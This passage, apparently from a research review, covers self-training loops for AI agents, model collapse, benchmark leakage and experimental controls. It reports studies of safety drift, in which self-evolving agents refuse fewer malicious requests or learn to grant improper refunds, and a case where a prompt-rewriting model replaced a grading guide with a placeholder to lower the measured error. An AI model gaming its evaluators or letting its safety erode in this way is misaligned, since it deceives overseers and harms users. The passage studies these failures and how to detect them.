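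Voting can also mislead a model long before this extreme. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on majority votes pushes a model towards the answer it already gives most often. If it gives the right answer 30% of the time and a particular wrong answer 40%, training will tend to make that wrong answer more common.

Later experiments show that these failures are widespread but differ in how much harm they do. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), long training on the model's own confidence caused problems for every model, and long training on majority votes did so for every model except one specialised in mathematics. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that after a majority-vote collapse, models scored about the same as before on other kinds of task, probably because they had mainly learned to insert a fixed answer at the end. Rewards for confidence,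 by contrast, concentrated the model's probability on a few tokens (words or parts of words), which also affected other tasks.

Performance can collapse even when an outside judge supplies the reward. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on competitive programming, with rewards from an automatic code checker. Pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% over the first 50 updates but fell almost to zero by update 200, even though the tasks had not changed and the training was meant to raise that score. Lin suggests that the update rule, REINFORCE, had narrowed the policy around brittle patterns that earned rewards. This was a single run, but shorter runs with two sizes of model showed the same rise and fall.

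### Model collapse and retained data

Repeated training can lose information even without a judge. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) defines model collapse as the gradual decline of a generative model that trains repeatedly on its own output, and attributes it mainly to the loss of information about the real data. Suppose a useful move appears in 1% of an agent's recordings. If the agent makes 100 new recordings and uses the move at the same rate, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains it. If none does, and the new recordings replace the old data, the next version has no examples of the move to learn from.

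*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse did not occur when generated data accumulated alongside the real data instead of replacing it. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) points to a conflicting theoretical result that collapse persists even when real and generated data are mixed, and suggests that each round may need fresh real data. The results may conflict partly because they define collapse differently. The 2024 paper tested whether errors grow without limit, and a model can avoid that while still losing some quality or variety.

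Keeping data from earlier rounds means later rounds need more compute. If every round adds as much data as the original set contained, then after nine rounds the training set is ten times as large and the original data make up a tenth of it. DAgger keeps all its data, while Yu and colleagues' robot fleet trained only on recent successes.

Agents also differ from the models in these studies because their environment and judge can add new information in each round. According to *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026), when that information runs out, further training behaves like self-distillation, in which a model learns to copy itself. Retained data can preserve what the agent already knew but can't correct a judge that accepts the wrong attempts.

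### Safety behaviour that drifts

A training loop can improve the skill it measures while weakening behaviour it doesn't measure. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested models that had trained by inventing and solving their own coding problems, with a program checking the solutions. The share of harmful requests that a seven-billion-parameter model handled safely fell from 64.0% to 59.5%. A version specialised in programming refused 31.3% of requests for malicious code before self-training and 0.6% afterwards.

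The first change amounts to 18 of 400 requests, which on its own could be due to chance. But all four models of this kind declined on every safety test they took. Shao and colleagues tested checkpoints every ten steps and found a gradual decline. They also tested SEAgent, which operates a computer and trains on tasks suited to its current ability. Its rate of completing unsafe actions rose from 39.5% to 55.3%.

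Drift can also happen with frozen weights if the agent stores its experience in memory. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent's behaviour was stable for 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to associate refunds with good ratings. Its safety had collapsed by round 60.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, gave agents memories of harmless tasks only. All seven models they tested then complied with more harmful requests on all three benchmarks. On a web benchmark, GPT-4o's compliance rate rose from 37% to 50%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17% to 23%. Adding the same amount of other text to the prompt had almost no effect on that benchmark, which is good evidence that the content of the memories was responsible. The memories showed the agents how to finish tasks but never when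 to refuse one. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm but also made the agents refuse more harmless requests.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of personal assistants, only one of which could update its instructions, memory or skills. The updating assistants usually completed more tasks but made safety mistakes that their counterparts avoided, such as sharing private information with someone who didn't need it. Das and colleagues searched for tasks on which only the updating assistant would fail, so the results show that updates can cause such failures, but not how often they would in ordinary use.

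Attempts to repair the damage afterwards have only partly worked. Extra safety training required more computing and raised the seven-billion-parameter model from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original 64.0%. In another experiment, accumulated memories had lowered a coding agent's refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references instead of rules took almost no effort, but raised the rate only to 66.9%.

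### Outside checks and frozen judges

A few correct answers can show when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of their problems, about 170, and used the correct answers to find when accuracy peaked. At that point, the model was also close to its best on the other tests. This method takes little work where answers exist, but it stops the decline without letting the model continue to improve.

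Lin tried a similar rule in a series of ten short training runs, stopping each run soon after its peak and starting the next from the best checkpoint. The final pass@1 averaged 22.2%, compared with 11.8% without the rule. Switching from REINFORCE to GRPO without the rule gave 20.7%. Combining the two gave only 17.0%, because one of the three series collapsed in its last run. These results include too few repetitions to show which method is best, but they do show that neither reliably prevents a collapse.

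Mechanical rules can catch some failures that a model's judgement would miss. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a loop in which one language model rewrote the instructions for another, which graded code from 1 to 5. The first model replaced the entire grading guide with a placeholder. The grader then produced no usable scores, so a backup routine gave everything a 3. Because 3 was close to the human average, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop kept the change. Wahi's later system lets simple mechanical checks overrule a model's approval. However, somebody has to write those checks, and they can't assess qualities that are hard to reduce to simple rules.

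Freezing the judge removes one way to game it. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote on every problem before training began, and used those votes as the answer key throughout. Training was much more stable than with constantly updated votes and reached about the same accuracy. The policy could no longer earn rewards by giving the same answer to every problem, because its answers no longer affected the key. However, the original model's mistakes remain in the key even after the policy has learned better. When a frozen judge scores new attempts, as Ghasemipour and colleagues' steps-to-go model does, the policy can also still learn to exploit the judge's flaws.

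### Testing each update before accepting it

Developers can also test each proposed update and reject those that don't help, but accepting every update that scores higher works poorly because scores vary by chance. On a test of 100 tasks, an agent with a true success rate of 50% will often score anywhere from 45% to 55%, so a change with no real effect looks like an improvement almost half the time.

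*PACE* (2026) measured how mistaken changes build up in agents that modify themselves. Accepting every apparent improvement led to 13 to 21 changes per run, and a more careful check found that 72% to 100% of them were not real improvements. For the smallest model, the accumulated changes lowered accuracy on separate tasks by 4.9 percentage points. Using statistical tests to decide which changes to accept reduced the number to less than one per run on average and kept accuracy at its starting level.

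*SAGE* (2026) compares the old and new versions of an agent task by task, and accepts a change only if the new version's wins reliably outnumber its losses. In 19 of 20 settings, this reduced how often updates made the agent worse. On one mathematics benchmark, that rate fell from 36.5% to zero and the final score rose from 34.15 to 48.78.

Testing whether an update helps mostly requires extra attempts. To detect an improvement from 50% to 52% with the usual statistical standards, developers would need about 9,800 independent tasks for each version, although running both on the same tasks can reduce this. A smaller test will miss many real but modest gains. Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a worthless update will be accepted. If each one has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 will pass. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*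 (2026) makes the standard stricter as the number of updates grows, but does not prove that the whole system is safe when the agent can adapt its proposals to the test.

A test also protects only the behaviour it covers. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), most of the rejected updates fixed their target problem but damaged something else. Each round checked at most two examples of behaviour the update was supposed to preserve, so other damage could have gone unnoticed. Shao and colleagues recommend a safety test before any update goes live, but did not measure how well one works. Jiang considers it an open question whether a loop can preserve a safety property from round to round without human input.

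## How a learned skill is told apart from leaked data

If an agent's test score rises after an update, the agent may have learned something or may already have seen the answers, and the score alone does not show which. Data leakage means that test answers, or close equivalents, reach the model by a route the experiment does not count as learning, so what counts as leakage depends on what the researchers claim. Walkthrough videos are a fair input for an agent that is meant to learn from videos, but they would be leakage if the researchers claimed that the agent had found its own way through an unknown game.

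### Where an apparent new skill can come from

| Route | Example | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions in the pretraining data | A benchmark's problems and solutions are on a public website | Leakage |
| Test tasks in the self-training data | Patel and colleagues' web agent practised on the tasks that measured its progress | Leakage, if the claim is about new tasks |
| Outside demonstrations of the same task | ASH's YouTube videos | Legitimate if declared |
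| A judge or task setter that knows the answer | The answers that *STaR* gave its model as hints | Legitimate in training if declared, leakage if the help continues during the test |
| Hidden game state | A program reads an opponent's position from the game's memory | Legitimate if declared and if every agent in the comparison gets it |
| A starting score that is too low | A badly formatted prompt makes the initial checkpoint fail | A measurement error, which researchers should correct |

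A skill is just as real when an agent learns it with the help of demonstrations or judges. But if an agent learns to fight from videos, its developers can't conclude that the agent learned the skill from its own attempts. They have to declare any demonstrations and judges they used so that others can tell where the skill came from.

A task setter can also cause leakage indirectly. SIMA 2's task setter, for example, can take the agent's evaluation results into account when setting tasks. This is a normal way to teach, but it lets the final test influence training if that test repeats the evaluation tasks.

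Access to hidden game state mainly distorts comparisons between agents. Schneider and colleagues point out that some language-model agents have played Pokémon Emerald with software that reads the game's memory. Such an agent might receive a door's position as text, while ASH has to recognise the door on the screen. If the first agent gets further, that may be only because its task was easier.

When the starting score understates what the agent could already do, the score can rise later without the agent receiving any new information.

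### Random rewards that raised mathematics scores

The clearest warning comes from *Spurious Rewards* (2025), in which Shao, Li and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics. They started from the same training questions and kept the settings the same, but changed the rule for giving rewards. One rule rewarded correct answers. Another ignored the answer and gave each response a 50% chance of a reward. For a third, they kept only questions on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded responses that gave that wrong answer.

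The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The table shows its accuracy after 300 training steps.

| What earned a reward | Accuracy | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 78.5% | 29.1 |
| The original model's most common answer | 76.5% | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 73.5% | 24.1 |
| Chance | 70.8% | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 63.2% | 13.8 |

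Random rewards carried no information about mathematics, yet they produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. But OLMo2-7B, an open model from another family, improved substantially only with correct rewards, and Llama models mostly stayed the same or got worse with random and wrong rewards.

This matters for studies that train Qwen models with weak supervision. For example, Shafayat and colleagues tested majority-vote rewards on the same Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A large gain on that model doesn't by itself show that it learned anything from the votes.

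### How a random reward can change a model

Random rewards should push each choice up about as often as down. Shao and colleagues trace the imbalance to the limit that GRPO places on each update. For each token, the method computes the ratio

r = new probability / old probability.

With a limit of 0.2, a positive advantage stops raising the token's probability once r passes 1.2, and a negative advantage stops lowering it once r falls below 0.8. Beyond either limit, any remaining update moves the probability back towards its old value.

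Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Reasoning or Memorization?* why clipping favours what the model already does. In their example, the limits are 20% below and above a token's old probability. A token with an old probability of 0.5 can reach either limit, at 0.4 or 0.6, so the corrections in the two directions roughly cancel. For a token with an old probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which is impossible, so the token can reach only the lower limit, at 0.68, where the correction pushes it up. Over many updates, likely tokens become more likely whatever the rewards are.

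Shao and colleagues tested this by removing the effect of the limit in three ways. Random rewards then brought no reliable improvement in 650 steps. But results without the limit varied widely between runs, and some runs improved by chance, so a single successful run with random rewards would prove little.

One habit that training strengthened in Qwen2.5-Math-7B was writing Python code as part of its reasoning. The model could not run the code and made up the output. Before training, 65% of its responses contained code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of responses without code. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share with code to 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of response had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the overall score by about ten points, roughly half the actual gain. The rest must have had other causes, and Shao and colleagues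 mention less repetition as one possibility.

The habit of writing code doesn't fully explain why the model improved with correct rewards. The share of responses with code rose at first and then fell, while the model got better at reasoning in words. When Shao and colleagues rewarded only correct responses without code, the model still improved.

### How much a better prompt could do

Some of the gain was available without training. When Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin each response with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. In a later post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, they reported that adding irrelevant placeholder text to the prompt raised accuracy by 19.4 points, to about 68.8%. That is only two points below the accuracy of the model trained on random rewards.

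This comparison somewhat favours the prompt, because the trained model might also have done better with a different one. It still shows that 49.4% was a poor estimate of what the initial checkpoint could do. The model trained on correct answers scored 78.5%, almost ten points above the score with placeholder text.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found that most of the seven popular reinforcement-learning papers they examined, including *Spurious Rewards*, reported low scores for their starting models. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model had in other evaluations. They compared published scores instead of running the models again, and some of the higher starting scores came from prompts with worked examples, so a better test might have raised the trained models' scores too. Their criticism shows that the reported gains are unreliable, but not that training had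 no effect.

Researchers often wrap each question in a chat template, a fixed format for conversations. Wu and colleagues found that the template substantially lowered the accuracy of the Qwen base model, which had not trained on conversations in this format. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought the model back to the score it could reach without the template.

### Finishing a question the model has seen only in part

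A model may also do well on a benchmark because it memorised the problems. To test for this, Wu and colleagues gave models the beginning of a question to complete. One prompt stopped after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B correctly completed the question, which is how many such n make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power, and then gave the right answer, 7, while Llama3.1-8B made up a different question.

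The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a question word for word after seeing the first 60%.

| Benchmark | Number of questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 100 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions correctly after seeing only 60% of each, compared with 2.0% on LiveMathBench. Nobody can reliably solve a problem whose last condition is missing, so this is very strong evidence that the model had memorised much of MATH-500. The two AIME contests have the same format, but Qwen could complete questions only from the older one, which helps rule out the explanation that it is good at guessing how competition questions end.

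A low completion rate is weaker evidence that a benchmark is clean. The model may have seen a translation or paraphrase, which the test would miss because the wording differs.

### Freshly generated arithmetic

Wu and colleagues then repeated the reward experiment with problems that no website could have contained. Their RandomCalculation generator uses one to 20 arithmetic operations to combine whole numbers from 0 to 100 and fractions, squares and cubes made from them. Whole numbers alone give about 10¹⁵ sequences of six numbers and five operations. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of a given length and tested it on 300 others.

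The exact answers often have many decimal places, so a reward only for exact answers would almost always be zero. They used partial credit instead:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1),

where a is the model's answer and b the correct one. (The actual formula adds a tiny constant to |b| to avoid division by zero.) If the correct answer is 100, an answer of 100.2 earns 0.899 and an answer of 150 earns 0.25.

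With correct rewards, the model improved steadily on problems with five and ten operations, and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the initial checkpoint. With random rewards, training was unstable and did not reliably improve performance. When Wu and colleagues reversed the rewards, performance collapsed. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct also needed correct rewards to improve, but never beat its own best of 16.

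This rules out one simple explanation of the original result, that Qwen is so good at mathematics that any training will improve it. Wu and colleagues also conclude that memorised answers were the main reason random rewards worked on MATH-500. Their experiment supports this conclusion less strongly, because the two sets of problems differ in more than familiarity. MATH-500 has many kinds of questions written in words, while RandomCalculation has only long calculations. Writing code that nobody runs may help a model set up a word problem without helping it do arithmetic to many decimal places.

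Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in familiar benchmark questions, so it wasn't just repeating stored answers. But it stopped using code when they retold the same problem as a different story. The model may have memorised both final answers and methods tied to familiar wording.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) attributes the effect of random rewards mainly to changes in how varied the model's responses are. It used training problems that do not appear in Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources, but the model could still have memorised the test problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the layers of the network that retrieve memorised answers. It treats every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked. However, the model could have got some of those questions wrong at first because of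 the answer's format, so the method assumes part of what it sets out to explain.

In the February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues write that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models need not reflect a real improvement in capability. Memorised answers, stronger habits and better formatting can all produce such gains without the model learning any new mathematics, and the experiments don't settle how much each contributed.

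### Controls and what they rule out

To test whether a gain came only from trying more often, researchers can give the initial checkpoint as many attempts as the trained agent had. Suppose a loop runs for five rounds, with eight attempts at each task per round. An unchanged policy with a 3% chance of success per attempt on each task would solve about 70% of the tasks at least once in those 40 attempts. The initial checkpoint should also get an equally good prompt and the same limits on time and text. This control can't detect memorised answers, since the initial checkpoint may have memorised them too.

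A second control keeps the data the same and changes the learning signal. Training on random rewards puts the model through the same process, but the rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. In the MATH-500 experiment, training on correct rewards beat training on random ones by 7.7 points, and only that difference can reflect what the correct answers added. In a comparable control in ASH, the same videos were much more useful when a more experienced IDM labeled them.

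Randomised instances prevent an agent from succeeding by repeating a stored answer or a fixed sequence of actions, but only if the changes affect what the agent must do. If a game changes a door's colour but not its position, a memorised route will still work. And if only the numbers in a question change, a model may still recognise the wording and recall a suitable method, as Qwen seems to have done.

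A test environment created after the model's training data was collected can't be in that data. Shao and colleagues found that random and wrong-answer rewards each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, which came out after the training data of every model they used, rewarding anything other than the correct answer changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. This is what we would expect if the older questions had leaked, but the evidence is weak because each contest has only 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points. A new environment is also a good control for memorised answers but not for familiar skills, because it may closely resemble old ones.

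Researchers can also mislead themselves by measuring many things and reporting only those that improved, since some will seem to improve by chance. Choosing the measures, test tasks and statistical test in advance prevents this. It doesn't prevent leakage, because a model that has memorised a benchmark will score well on it even if the measures were chosen in advance.

### A worked design: an agent that edits its own weights

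*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* combines several of these controls. Its agent, based on Qwen3.5-27B, does household tasks in ALFWorld. Between periods of work, the agent reviews records of its practice and writes a short program that changes its own weights. The method doesn't use gradient training, but the same evaluation would also work for an agent trained with gradients.

On the one night that produced a lasting change, the agent found that all 1,366 wasted steps in its practice records occurred because its reasoning used up the 512-token reply limit before it named an action. The agent compared its internal activity during short and overlong replies and changed one of its 1,184 arrays of weights to make long replies less common.

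Before keeping a change, the agent had to check it once on tasks kept out of its practice. The final evaluation used a separate set of tasks. Both versions of the agent attempted each task 48 times with the same random seeds, which are the numbers that determine the chance events in a run.

| Tasks completed in the final evaluation | Unchanged agent | Edited agent |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 41.6% | 45.2% |
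| Rooms that also appear in practice | 45.8% | 48.4% |
| Rooms the agent never practised in | 37.8% | 42.2% |

The agent gained 3.6 points overall (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.2). About half the tasks took place in rooms where it had never practised, and it gained at least as much there as in familiar rooms. It therefore can't have improved just by learning where things were.

The edit reduced the share of wasted steps by 6.3 points in the separate check and by 6.4 in the final evaluation, so the earlier result was not due to overfitting. On another night, a different edit seemed to help on practice tasks but not in the check, so the agent discarded it. The agent kept only one edit in four nights. The discarded edit also shows that not every small change to the weights helps, although a random edit of the same size would have been a better control.

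The researchers fixed the tasks, seeds, main measure and statistical test before running the final evaluation. They already knew something about how the edit performed, because they had tested it with eight seeds per task and found the results too noisy. The final evaluation was larger, and its new seeds protect against luck in the earlier test. The researchers added four more measures while the evaluation was running, but before anyone had looked at the results. All five measures improved by more than chance could plausibly explain.

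This is good evidence of a real but small improvement, but not of a new household skill. The share of steps without an action fell from 45.9% to 39.5%, and the agent used the steps it saved to move around and handle objects, which it could already do. Both versions had the same 512-token limit, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage would remain if the unchanged agent had room to finish its replies. If a higher limit removed most of the advantage, the test's settings would partly explain the low starting score.

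Pretraining is another possible source of leakage. ALFWorld has been public since 2021, so Qwen3.5 may have seen its tasks, including those in rooms the agent never practised in. This knowledge would normally help both versions equally and cancel out in the comparison, unless the edit made memorised material easier to retrieve, as random rewards may have done in the MATH-500 experiments.

### Separating ASH's route from its battles

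ASH's training videos covered the whole route used in the evaluation. Schneider and colleagues searched in English and Spanish for complete walkthroughs of Pokémon Emerald, and for episodes numbered 1 to 80 to include long series. The walkthroughs are a legitimate input because the researchers describe this openly and claim that ASH learns from internet video. But they limit what ASH's progress through the game can show, because the towns and roads are in the same places for every player, and an agent could pass many milestones by going where people in the videos went.

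ASH's wins in randomised battles are much better evidence of a general skill than its progress along the route. In a battle, the player doesn't know which move the opponent will choose, attacks do varying amounts of damage, and a Pokémon may be put to sleep or poisoned. But Schneider and colleagues don't explain what they randomised, so we can't tell how much the test battles differed from those in the videos.

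A modified version of the game with a different map would test whether ASH could find its own way. Researchers would have to remove any videos of the new map before training, since 16.5% of a sample of the videos showed either a modified version or the wrong game. If ASH still won its battles but got lost between towns, that would suggest it had learned a general skill for battles but had copied its route from the videos.

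For the PASS@(k,T) experiment, the most useful addition would be a run with random rewards, because the experiment started from a Qwen2.5 model and such models can improve even with uninformative rewards. For SIMA 2, it would help to run the initial checkpoint many times on tasks such as putting out a campfire.

The table applies the controls to these experiments and to the robots that practised with steps-to-go rewards.

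| Control | ASH | SIMA 2 in ASKA | Steps-to-go robots | PASS@(k,T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal attempts for the initial checkpoint | Unclear: no battles won, but the number is not given | Not reported | Not reported: success rates are for single attempts | Yes: 64 attempts per question for each model |
| Same data, different learning signal | Partly: same videos, labelled by an early or a late IDM | Not reported | Partly: same starting policy, three different judges | Partly: same questions, with rewards or scripted searches to copy |
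| Randomised instances | Yes for battles, no for the route | No for the fixed tasks | Partly: the objects' positions vary | No: a fixed set of questions |
| Newer than the training data | No: the agent trains on videos of the test game | Mostly: a recent game, kept out of the agent's earlier training | Partly: no robot demonstration included the banana | No: the model may have known some answers already |
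| Measures fixed in advance | Not reported, though the milestones follow published walkthroughs | Not reported, and the training judge also scored the fixed tasks | Not reported | Not reported |
| Outside inputs to declare | Thousands of videos of the same game | Gemini, and human play in other games | Robot demonstrations, and a model pretrained on images and text | An answer key, and paragraphs to search |
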